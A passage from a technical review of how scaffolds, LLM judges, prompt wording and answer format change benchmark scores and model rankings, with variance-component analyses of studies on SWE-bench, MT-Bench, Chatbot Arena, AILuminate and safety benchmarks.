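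Neither figure is clearly right. Counting the failures penalises the model and scaffold for a connection fault, although a customer at the time would have met the same fault. Leaving them out could favour the affected scaffolds if the fault occurred more often on questions that needed a web page. Starace reports both figures, so readers can at least see that hosting alone could halve the apparent effect of the scaffold.

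### Score ranges on SWE-bench

Much of the evidence people cite for the importance of scaffolds consists of ranges, the differences between a model's best and worst scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) collected such ranges from the public SWE-bench leaderboards, to which teams submit results from their own systems. Only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified named a single usable model. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range across nine scaffolds was 29.8 points. By comparison, the top thirty submissions all lie within 8.8 points of each other.

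These ranges combine the scaffold's main effect with the interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%, when HAL Generalist replaced a specialist scaffold. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points, but o4-mini lost nearly 48. Only the extra loss of nearly 14 points would change how o4-mini compares with the other two.

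Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive model, in which each score is the sum of an overall average, a scaffold effect and a model effect, with no interaction. Its R-squared of 0.989 is weaker evidence against an interaction than it seems, because the fit used only 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models. The additive model has 16 parameters (the overall average, nine scaffold effects and six model effects), which leaves four degrees of freedom. Even random numbers would give an average R-squared of 15/19, or 0.79.

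With this correction, the unexplained variance is (1 − 0.989) × 19/4, or about 5% of the total. The total variance is very large because the fitted scaffold effects span 38 points and the fitted model effects span 48. If the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 5% of their variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% range for that estimate is about 2 to 10 points. The 3.4-point estimate is slightly larger than the interaction in the running example, which was enough to stop a benchmark from separating most pairs of models. A high R-squared therefore shows only that the interaction is small compared with the differences between old and new scaffolds and between weak and strong models.

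Liu and colleagues also tested the interaction directly. For each set of two models and two scaffolds with all four results, they calculated how much the gap between the scaffolds changed from one model to the other. Six of the nine changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. Agentless and EPAM AI/Run ranked in the opposite order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with GPT-4o, and the gap between them changed by 15.1 points.

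Some of this may reflect changes in the scaffolds over time. The tests account for chance variation across the 500 tasks but treat each submission as fixed. When a team later resubmitted the same scaffold and model, the score typically changed by 5.4 points. In an extreme case, three submissions of EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. If every submission varies by the typical amount, the change in a gap would have a standard deviation of about 11 points even without a consistent interaction. Teams had also tuned their scaffolds to different degrees, so Liu and colleagues make no causal claim. Their tests show that these submissions don't fit an additive pattern, which is weaker evidence than a crossed experiment would give.

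### Why rankings can still look stable

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) appears to contradict all of this. It covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and reports that rank order stays stable when the scaffold changes, while predictions of absolute scores get worse. The rank correlation was 0.92 with the best selection method for each benchmark, and the R-squared for predicting absolute scores was 0.65.

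Ndzomga wanted to save money on evaluation by running fewer tasks. For each scaffold in turn, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using only results from the other scaffolds, then tested whether the agents under the held-out scaffold ranked in the same order on the subset as on the full benchmark.

Both scores in that comparison come from the same model under the same scaffold. A model that suits the scaffold scores higher on both the subset and the full benchmark, so the agreement remains high. The comparison therefore can't detect even a large model-by-scaffold interaction. Part of the agreement is also automatic, because the subset's tasks belong to the full benchmark. Ndzomga's result is good evidence that a well-chosen half of the tasks can rank systems, which is consistent with Hardy and colleagues' finding that the benchmarks rank systems with a reliability above 0.93. Ndzomga's result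 does not show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

Even a direct comparison of model rankings could give a high correlation if it included models of very different ability, as leaderboards often do. The submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved between 2 and 396 of its 500 tasks. If the running example, where the interaction effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, had unlimited tasks, the correlation between models' scores under two scaffolds would depend on how much the models differ in ability.

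| Standard deviation of models' true averages (points) | Correlation between two scaffolds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 |

Models close together in the ranking would often change places even with a correlation of 0.98 across the whole pool. Two models whose true averages differ by 3 points would come out in opposite orders under 36% of pairs of scaffolds, or 48% if the interaction were 8 points, as the pooled leaderboard data suggest. Two that differ by 20 points would almost never change places.

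## How much the choice of judge matters

Judges are easier to study than scaffolds because an evaluator can store the models' answers and give the same text to each judge. Anand did this with 14 models, each under three prompt configurations, making 42 systems. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, producing about 350,000 judgments.

The items came from four sets. Three were samples of open-ended questions from the public benchmarks MT-Bench (42 items), AlpacaEval 2 (32) and Arena-Hard (17). Anand built the fourth to raise the variance between systems, which takes the place of V_m when an evaluation ranks systems. Anand tried 71 candidate questions on five systems, using a judge that was not one of the nine judges in the study, and kept the 38 on which the systems' scores differed most. The study used 30 of these.

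### The ceiling under one judge

The table gives the reliability ceiling for ranking systems with one judge and unlimited items. The last two columns give the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items, if each judge scores every answer three times.

| Item set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges (95% interval) | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
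|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 (0.68 to 0.87) | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 (0.71 to 0.90) | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 (0.89 to 0.95) | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 (0.86 to 0.95) | 2 | 1 |

None of the item sets reaches 0.8 when all nine judges count as possible choices. With only the six current judges, three item sets do, although the interval for AlpacaEval 2 extends well below 0.8 and the Arena-Hard estimate comes from only 17 items. On MT-Bench, going from nine judges to six lowers the ratio of V_mc to the variance between systems from two thirds to a quarter, the same ratio as in the running example.

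Both columns use the same questions and answers. They differ only in whether they include the weak judge, the outdated one and the duplicate. Leaving out the outdated judge raises MT-Bench's ceiling to 0.649, and leaving out the weak one raises it to 0.691. A reliability figure for MT-Bench therefore means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers.

The right set of judges depends on the claim. Someone picking a judge today would pick a current model, so the six-judge figures apply. Someone comparing a new score with older published ones may have to include the outdated judges that earlier papers used, and then the judges' main effects also count as error. The six judges are still a narrow set because they come from only two developers.

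An evaluator should also state each judge's version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to an older and a newer version of three open-weight judges. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which is mostly a main effect. With Gemma, the direction of the shift depended on the proposal's quality, so the gaps between proposals changed too. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each one, so someone reading only the justifications would not have noticed the problem.

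### Ranking models instead of systems

The ceilings above are for ranking systems, and each of Anand's models appears as three systems, one for each prompt configuration. On MT-Bench, differences between prompt configurations of the same model make up 55.7% of the variance between systems. When Anand ranked models instead, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2.

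Even 0.404 may be too high for an ordinary evaluation. The formula gives a value close to this if the variance between configurations counts as neither signal nor error, which is reasonable when an evaluator averages over all the configurations of interest. If each model runs in just one configuration, picked separately for that model, this variance counts as error, and the published shares imply a ceiling of about 0.27.

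The screened set did not have this problem, because prompt configurations accounted for none of its variance between systems.

### Changing what the judge is asked

For the results so far, Anand gave the judges one general instruction to rate each answer as a whole. MT-Bench has its own scoring template, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and includes a reference answer for questions on mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand ran both the general instruction and the template on MT-Bench questions and compared them on the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges they had in common. The MT-Bench template raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items from 18 to 3. The ceiling of 0.798 matches the six-judge figure above by coincidence.

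Most of this gain came from spreading the systems further apart. The share of total variance due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, while the share due to the system-by-judge interaction, inferred from the ceilings, fell only from about 2.9% to 2.1%. The detectable difference with one judge and 30 items fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Anand changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The reference answers came from GPT-4, and a wrong one could lead every judge to the same mistake, which would also make the judges agree more.

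Small changes in the ceiling matter when it is near the target. Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the ceiling with MT-Bench's template was 0.804, and one judge could have reached 0.8 with 860 items. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, so no number of items would have been enough.

A bigger change is to replace scores with pairwise comparisons, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items with four judges, and ran every comparison in both answer orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.

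One likely reason is that the judges no longer have to agree on what a 3 or a 4 means. Suppose one judge gives two systems 5 and 3, and another gives them 4.5 and 3.5. They agree on which system is better but not on how much better, so the formula gives an interaction of 0.25 points in each cell. If the judges only say which system's answer is better, this kind of disagreement disappears.

Even with a ceiling of 0.986, one judge cannot reliably separate systems of similar quality. The ceiling is high because the systems in this experiment varied widely, winning between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between systems. The system-by-judge effects had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, slightly more than in the running example, so the smallest detectable gap with one judge is about 9.2 points, even with unlimited items.

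The published variance components suggest that most of the remaining error comes from the interaction, whereas Anand attributes it to measuring a win-or-lose outcome on a few hundred items. Even with AlpacaEval 2's full 805 items, the detectable gap would be 9.8 points, and the interaction would account for about nine tenths of the error variance. These components are rough because they come from only 11 systems and four judges, but they give no reason to think that more items would help much.

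Pairwise comparison also adds a testing condition, the order of the answers. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when it came second, a difference larger than the median win-rate improvement claimed in the papers Anand surveyed. The bias would cancel between systems facing the same opponent if they all gained equally from coming first, but the gain varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one of them. With so few items, some of that variation must be chance. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias.

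### Pairwise judges that disagree about developers

A second pairwise study, Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), found much larger interactions. It used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for one of two anonymous answers. The answers came from nine systems by five developers. Five current judges decided every comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and Han and Kim ranked the systems separately for each judge.

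As judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the voters on 30 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna matched them on 21, little better than the 18 expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement depended on which developer had made the system being judged. Luna's verdicts favoured Anthropic's systems by 24.5 points more than the human votes did, while Flash-Lite's favoured them by 11 points less. Three of the five judges leaned toward their own developer's systems, but Haiku marked down those of its developer, Anthropic, by 10.4 points. An evaluator therefore can't correct for these leanings just by assuming that judges prefer their own developer's systems.

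Applying the interaction formula to Han and Kim's figures for five judges and five developers gives effects with a standard deviation of about 10 points, or about 8 without Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. These figures are only loosely comparable with Anand's 3.3 points, because in the Arena data one developer's gain is another's loss, whereas Anand's systems all faced the same opponent. Still, the difference is large enough to show that pairwise comparison does not guarantee a small interaction.

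Adding verdicts made little difference for the judges that disagreed with the voters. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems where the human win rate was at least 10 percentage points from an even split, and measured how many verdicts a judge needed to pick the voters' winner 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached that rate on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed to reach it on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

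Chatbot Arena's voters may be wrong. Han and Kim suggest that larger judges might weigh correctness more and presentation less than casual users do, but they did not test this.

### Strict judges and safety scores

In many safety evaluations a single score has to pass a threshold, so judges' main effects and item-by-judge effects also count as error. Messing measured how judges affect scores on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether models respond unsafely to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Each of the 141 items was a prompt and a model's response to it. Three judges classified every response as safe or unsafe, with five prompt wordings, three temperature settings (which control randomness) and eight repeats.

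The item-by-judge interaction was the largest source of variance in the verdicts, at 43.9%, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges rated responses safe about equally often but disagreed about which ones were safe.

Messing calculates that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the benchmark's average score by 17.8%, and that using a single judge would increase it by 55%.

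About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most items. They disagreed about a few borderline cases, for example over whether a refusal was adequate.

Messing's analysis treats each response as an item and has no term for the model that wrote it, so, as Messing says explicitly, it does not capture interactions between judges and the models under test. The 43.9% therefore can't be compared with Anand's ceilings. It shows that the verdict on a borderline response depends heavily on the judge, but not whether a different judge would change which of two models looks safer.

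*AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper for version 1.0 of the benchmark, identifies judge errors as the largest source of error MLCommons had observed. MLCommons combined several judges and tuned them to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. The benchmark grades systems both against a fixed threshold and by comparison with other systems. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of responses be classified as unsafe. A model that never gives an unsafe answer would miss this grade if the judges wrongly flagged 0.2% of its responses.

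The other four grades compare a model's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference system scored by the same judges. A model gets "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Fair" if it is between 1.5 and 3 times. *AILuminate* argues that this comparison greatly reduces the impact of the judges' errors, since those errors affect both systems.

The reduction is only partial, because false alarms add to a rate instead of multiplying it. Suppose a model truly gives unsafe answers 4% of the time and the reference system 2%. The ratio is 2, for a grade of "Fair". If the judges also flag 3% of each system's safe responses, the measured rates become 6.9% and 4.9%, and the ratio falls to 1.4, for a grade of "Good". The order of the two systems is still correct, but the judges' strictness has improved the model's grade. If the judges flag one system's style of answer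 more often than another's, even the order may be wrong. That would be a model-by-judge interaction, which neither study measured.

### When judges agree but are wrong

Reliability in Anand's study measures whether different judges and items would give the same result, not whether that result is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always reads two degrees too high.

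Anand compared the judges with human raters using SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems summarized 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the judges' reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but their agreement with the experts' consensus, measured by Kendall's τ, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

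We can also use the human ratings to compare people and language models as judges. The table shows the rater-by-system variance as a fraction of the variance between systems, and the ceiling this implies for a single rater.

| Rater | Interaction relative to differences between systems | Ceiling with one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
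| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Replacing a language-model judge with one human expert would therefore have made the ranking less reproducible. The figure for crowd workers is unreliable because their ratings hardly distinguished the systems. Anand warns that the result covers only one aspect of quality on one old summarisation task, which may make the language models look like better judges than they are.

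The experts' disagreements also limit how well any judge can match them. Averaging three experts raises that limit to about 0.90. If the judges measured exactly the same quality as the experts and all scores followed a bell curve, the expected τ would rise from about 0.59 to 0.76 as the judges' reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959. The observed rise, from 0.596 to 0.710, is not far short of that, so it is weaker evidence of a shared error than it appears from the raw numbers.

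The results for the best systems are more worrying. In every design Anand tried, the judges found only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, while guessing would find 18.8%. That is much worse than the overall correlation suggests, and adding more items or judges did not improve the result.

A bias that all judges share can raise reliability, because the variance it adds counts toward V_m as if it came from quality. Suppose that in the running example 9 of the 36 in V_m came from a shared preference for long answers and 27 from real quality, and that the two were uncorrelated. With unlimited items and judges, reliability would approach 1, but the correlation between measured scores and real quality could not exceed √(27/36), or about 0.87.

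In Anand's data, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public item sets, though some longer answers may really have been better. On the screened set, where the questions explicitly limited format and length, the correlation between length and score was practically zero.

Repeating the same test does not reveal such biases either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent as long as the order stays the same. They also found that a judge's rank could change by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one task may be a poor choice for another.

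Asking a second judge is a better check, but it can only find errors that the judges don't share. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically significant human preference. Both got the same pair wrong, so comparing the two judges would not have exposed the mistake.

The three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The difference could mean that the judges share a bias or that some voters chose answers most people would consider worse. With only one vote per comparison, the data can't separate the two explanations. Han and Kim recommend having people label a small set of answers for the task at hand to see which judge agrees with them before relying on its verdicts.

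## Prompt wording, answer format and measured safety

On MMLU, the choice of questions can affect the average score far more than the wording of the prompt. Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, three temperature settings and eight repeats, then broke down the variance of the average score by source. Differences in difficulty between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance, differences between categories for 7.7%, and the item-by-model interaction for 10.5%. The prompt terms together accounted for only 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

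These shares describe the level of an average score. When two models answer the same questions, the 72.2% and the 7.7% cancel, leaving the item-by-model interaction and whatever part of the 2.7% is model-by-prompt interaction. Messing's average covers three models and four prompts, so for one model under one prompt the item-by-model term would be three times as large (31.5 on the same scale) and the model-by-prompt term twelve times as large (32.4 if it made up the whole 2.7%). The prompt could therefore matter as much as the items in a comparison on 200 questions, and far more on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000. But the 2.7% combines several terms, so the model-by-prompt interaction could also be close to zero.

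The low share also excludes one prompt that produced cut-off answers. Including it would have raised the share to 70%, mainly because the cut-off answers made the scoring fail. Researchers disagree about how many other reported prompt effects are also due to scoring failures.

### Spread and interaction in studies of prompts

Many studies report the spread of one model's scores across prompts, which mixes the model-by-prompt interaction with main effects and chance.

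In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that small changes in formatting could shift an open-weight model's accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tasks. They also found that the prompts that suited one model often didn't suit another, which suggests that models and prompts interact. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues compared rankings of models under different prompts, found weak to moderate correlations, and recommended averaging over many prompts.

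The third study, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* by Polo, Xu and colleagues, tested 15 open-weight models on MMLU's 57 subjects with 100 prompt templates. Averaged over all subjects, scores varied little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under all of them. Within a single subject, a model's scores with its best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points, and the best templates differed from model to model.

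Chance could explain a 10-point spread. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average. With the running example's variance components, a model's score on 250 questions would vary between templates with a standard deviation of √((V_ic + V_e)/250), or 2.1 points, even if no template had a lasting effect. The best and worst of 100 such scores would be about 10.5 points apart. The disagreement about templates rules out large main effects, but either chance or an interaction could produce it.

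Polo and colleagues also varied the judge's prompt on AlpacaEval 2.0, using 100 templates. Some templates led the judge to score all four models higher, which is a main effect. But the order of the models, which were similar in ability, still changed in 36% of the templates.

PromptEval fits a statistical model to a small sample of template-question pairs. It estimates the distribution of one model's scores over 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. To measure the interaction between model and template, an evaluator also has to compare the models template by template.

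Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on eight benchmarks. They altered prompts in ways that left the right answer unchanged, such as adding typos, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, or paraphrasing it. For each model separately, they divided the variance of its right-or-wrong marks into two parts:

variance of marks = variance between items + average variance within an item across prompts

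Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part's share of the total, which reached about half for some models. They ran each prompt only once, so they treat this figure as an upper bound that includes run-to-run noise.

The running example would give almost the same result. Within one model, the variance between items is V_i + V_mi = 1,100. The variance within an item across conditions is V_c + V_ic + V_mc + V_e = 1,125, or 51% of the total, and V_mc is only 9 of that. A brittleness of one half can therefore occur with a modest interaction between model and condition, so the score can't show whether prompts change which model is better.

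Their results for individual models show more about how models interact with testing conditions. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original prompt to the worst altered prompt of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding around the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
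| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |

The average drop is similar in both columns, at 8.1 and 8.8 points. The drops from word-level changes have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points across models, so they act mostly as a main effect, while the drops from padding have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Typos would leave most gaps between models roughly unchanged, but padding could change the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B by about 21 points.

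Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the ranking changes when the test is rerun unaltered, because models with similar scores would sometimes change places anyway.

### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results both with rigid methods and with a judge. The rigid methods compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, or extracted an answer by fixed rules. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

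On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
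| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

These correlations depend on the interaction, but also on chance and how much the models differ in ability. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its correlation of 0.50 may be low partly because of chance.

The spreads give a rough upper limit on V_mc, because the variance of one model's score across templates includes main effects and noise as well as the interaction. With a judge scoring ARC-Challenge, that variance averages about 0.5 or 1.1 squared points over the seven models, depending on which of two judges is used. If V_mc were 1, the smallest detectable gap with unlimited items would be 2.8 points, compared with 8.3 in the running example. However, all seven models averaged above 82%, and prompts may matter more on a harder test.

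A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. Rigid scoring is also appropriate if the finished product will reject answers in the wrong form.

People also marked a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. Wording changes individual answers, but many of these changes offset each other in the average.

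The results of Hua and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues agree more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the answer format but did not change the questions. In Romanou and colleagues' data, paraphrasing lowered the open-weight models' scores by about a point or less, while typos and padding caused the large drops. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, was an exception, and its score fell 5.7 points with paraphrasing. Some of the drop from padding could be a scoring failure, since the models had to reply with an answer letter.

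### Repeating the same prompt

Run-to-run noise can be much smaller than the effects of models and tasks. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test 30 times unchanged. On six tasks, they compared 12 models under one basic prompt and ten reasoning strategies with one model. Differences between repeats made up 0.6% of the variance in item scores in the model comparison and 1.2% in the strategy comparison.

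These percentages seem to cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model solves some items in one run and different ones in the next, its average barely changes, and that variation is counted in the unexplained 26.7% and 24.8%. Adding items reduces this item-by-item noise but not a whole-run shift, which affects every item and so acts like a testing condition. Such a shift might occur because the company hosting the model changed something that day.

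Repeating a run can also change the result of a close comparison, even when differences between runs account for a small share of the variance. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs. Better prompts and answer extraction corrected a bias and raised the average scores, but did not reduce the variation between runs. Potatmitis and colleagues did not cross models with strategies, so their data cannot show an interaction between the two.

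### Four safety benchmarks under four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied scaffolds, answer formats and scoring together. The preregistered main experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The sycophancy items describe a user with strong opinions and test whether the model goes along with those opinions.

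Each model took the benchmarks in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model can reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
- **Critic:** a second call reviews the answer for problems such as bias and falsehood, and the model may then revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model breaks the question into parts, separate calls to the same model (the workers) answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

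This produced 62,808 records, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded records were the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, which had come from a different version of Gemini.

Pooled across models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and both 90% intervals lay within the preregistered margin of ±2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

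The small pooled changes hide larger ones on individual benchmarks. The table gives the change from direct answers, in points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The critic lowered the BBQ score mainly by making models too cautious. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't and the correct response was to say so.

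A follow-up experiment varied only the instructions in such reviews and kept the same four calls in every version. The strictest instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, from a drop of 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 points for Mistral Large 2. The strictest instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 0.4 to 19 points. Minimal instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by at most 4 points. The wording of a prompt inside a scaffold can therefore create a model-by-condition interaction by itself.

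The largest disagreement between models appeared on the sycophancy items. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
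| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Opus scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce than with direct answers, while Llama scored 18.8 points higher. The gap between them shrank from 38.0 points to 2.4, a change of 35.6. With 500 items and the noise of the running example, that change has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain it. Opus also went from 6.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 13.6 behind.

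Applying the simplest estimator to this table, with the same noise, gives a V_mc of about 41 and a typical interaction effect of 6.4 points. Two models tested under one configuration would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be significant, however many items they answered. Without the map-reduce column, V_mc falls to about 3 and the required difference to about 5 points. A pilot study that left out map-reduce would have made the sycophancy ranking look fairly dependable.

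Gringras built the software for the experiment mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. When Gringras excluded Opus, the pooled effect of map-reduce fell to 5.6 points, and the interaction across the four benchmarks remained highly significant. Part of Opus's loss under map-reduce comes from answers the program could not read. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks combined, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points when those answers counted as failures and by 10.7 when they were left out.

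### What map-reduce removes from the question

In map-reduce, the workers receive only the sub-questions that the model wrote in the first step. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained recognisable answer options, but only 8 of 423 worker prompts did. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call, which included the options, had to match the workers' answers to one of them.

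To test this explanation, Gringras gave the answer options back to the workers on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama's 7.5-point loss. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, so restoring the options may not explain all of the recovery. In a separate test, asking for longer reasoning while leaving the question whole changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so extra reasoning does not explain the losses.

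The opposite changes on sycophancy probably have a different cause. When a model splits one of these questions into sub-questions, it may leave out the user's opinions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated views in 50% of cases and Llama in 26%. Opus resisted the user's opinion 19% of the time when it included such a mention and 46% when it did not, and the figures for Llama were 12% and 36%. Map-reduce may therefore often have hidden from Llama the opinion it would otherwise have followed. This is only an association, since the items with and without a mention were different. It also doesn't explain the result for DeepSeek, which mentioned the user's views most often, in 58% of cases, but lost only 4 points.

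### Multiple-choice and open answers

Gringras then tested the effect of answer format directly by having five models answer 220 items both as multiple-choice questions and in their own words. The AI factual recall items, which ask about facts such as how a model works, served as a control. Gringras fixed this design before collecting the data but treats the experiment as exploratory.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference (points) |
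|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Excluding the control, which had only ten items, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, and not always in the same direction. On MMLU every model did better with multiple choice, by 7 to 11 points, so the effect of format was mostly a main effect. On sycophancy the gain from open answers ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.2 to 33 for Opus. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points in multiple choice and trailed it by 15 in open answers. With 70 items, that 30-point change has a standard error of about 8 points if the noise is similar to that in the running example. The sycophancy gains imply format-by-model effects with a standard deviation of about 8 points, but this estimate has only four degrees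 of freedom because it comes from five models and two formats.

The comparison has a serious confound because the two formats were scored differently. A program read the letter from each multiple-choice answer, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open answers with a separate rubric for each benchmark. A lenient rubric would raise the open scores even if the models' answers were the same in substance. A language model audited 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but nobody has rescored the open answers by hand. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to format and scoring together, and does not claim that the models became safer or less safe.

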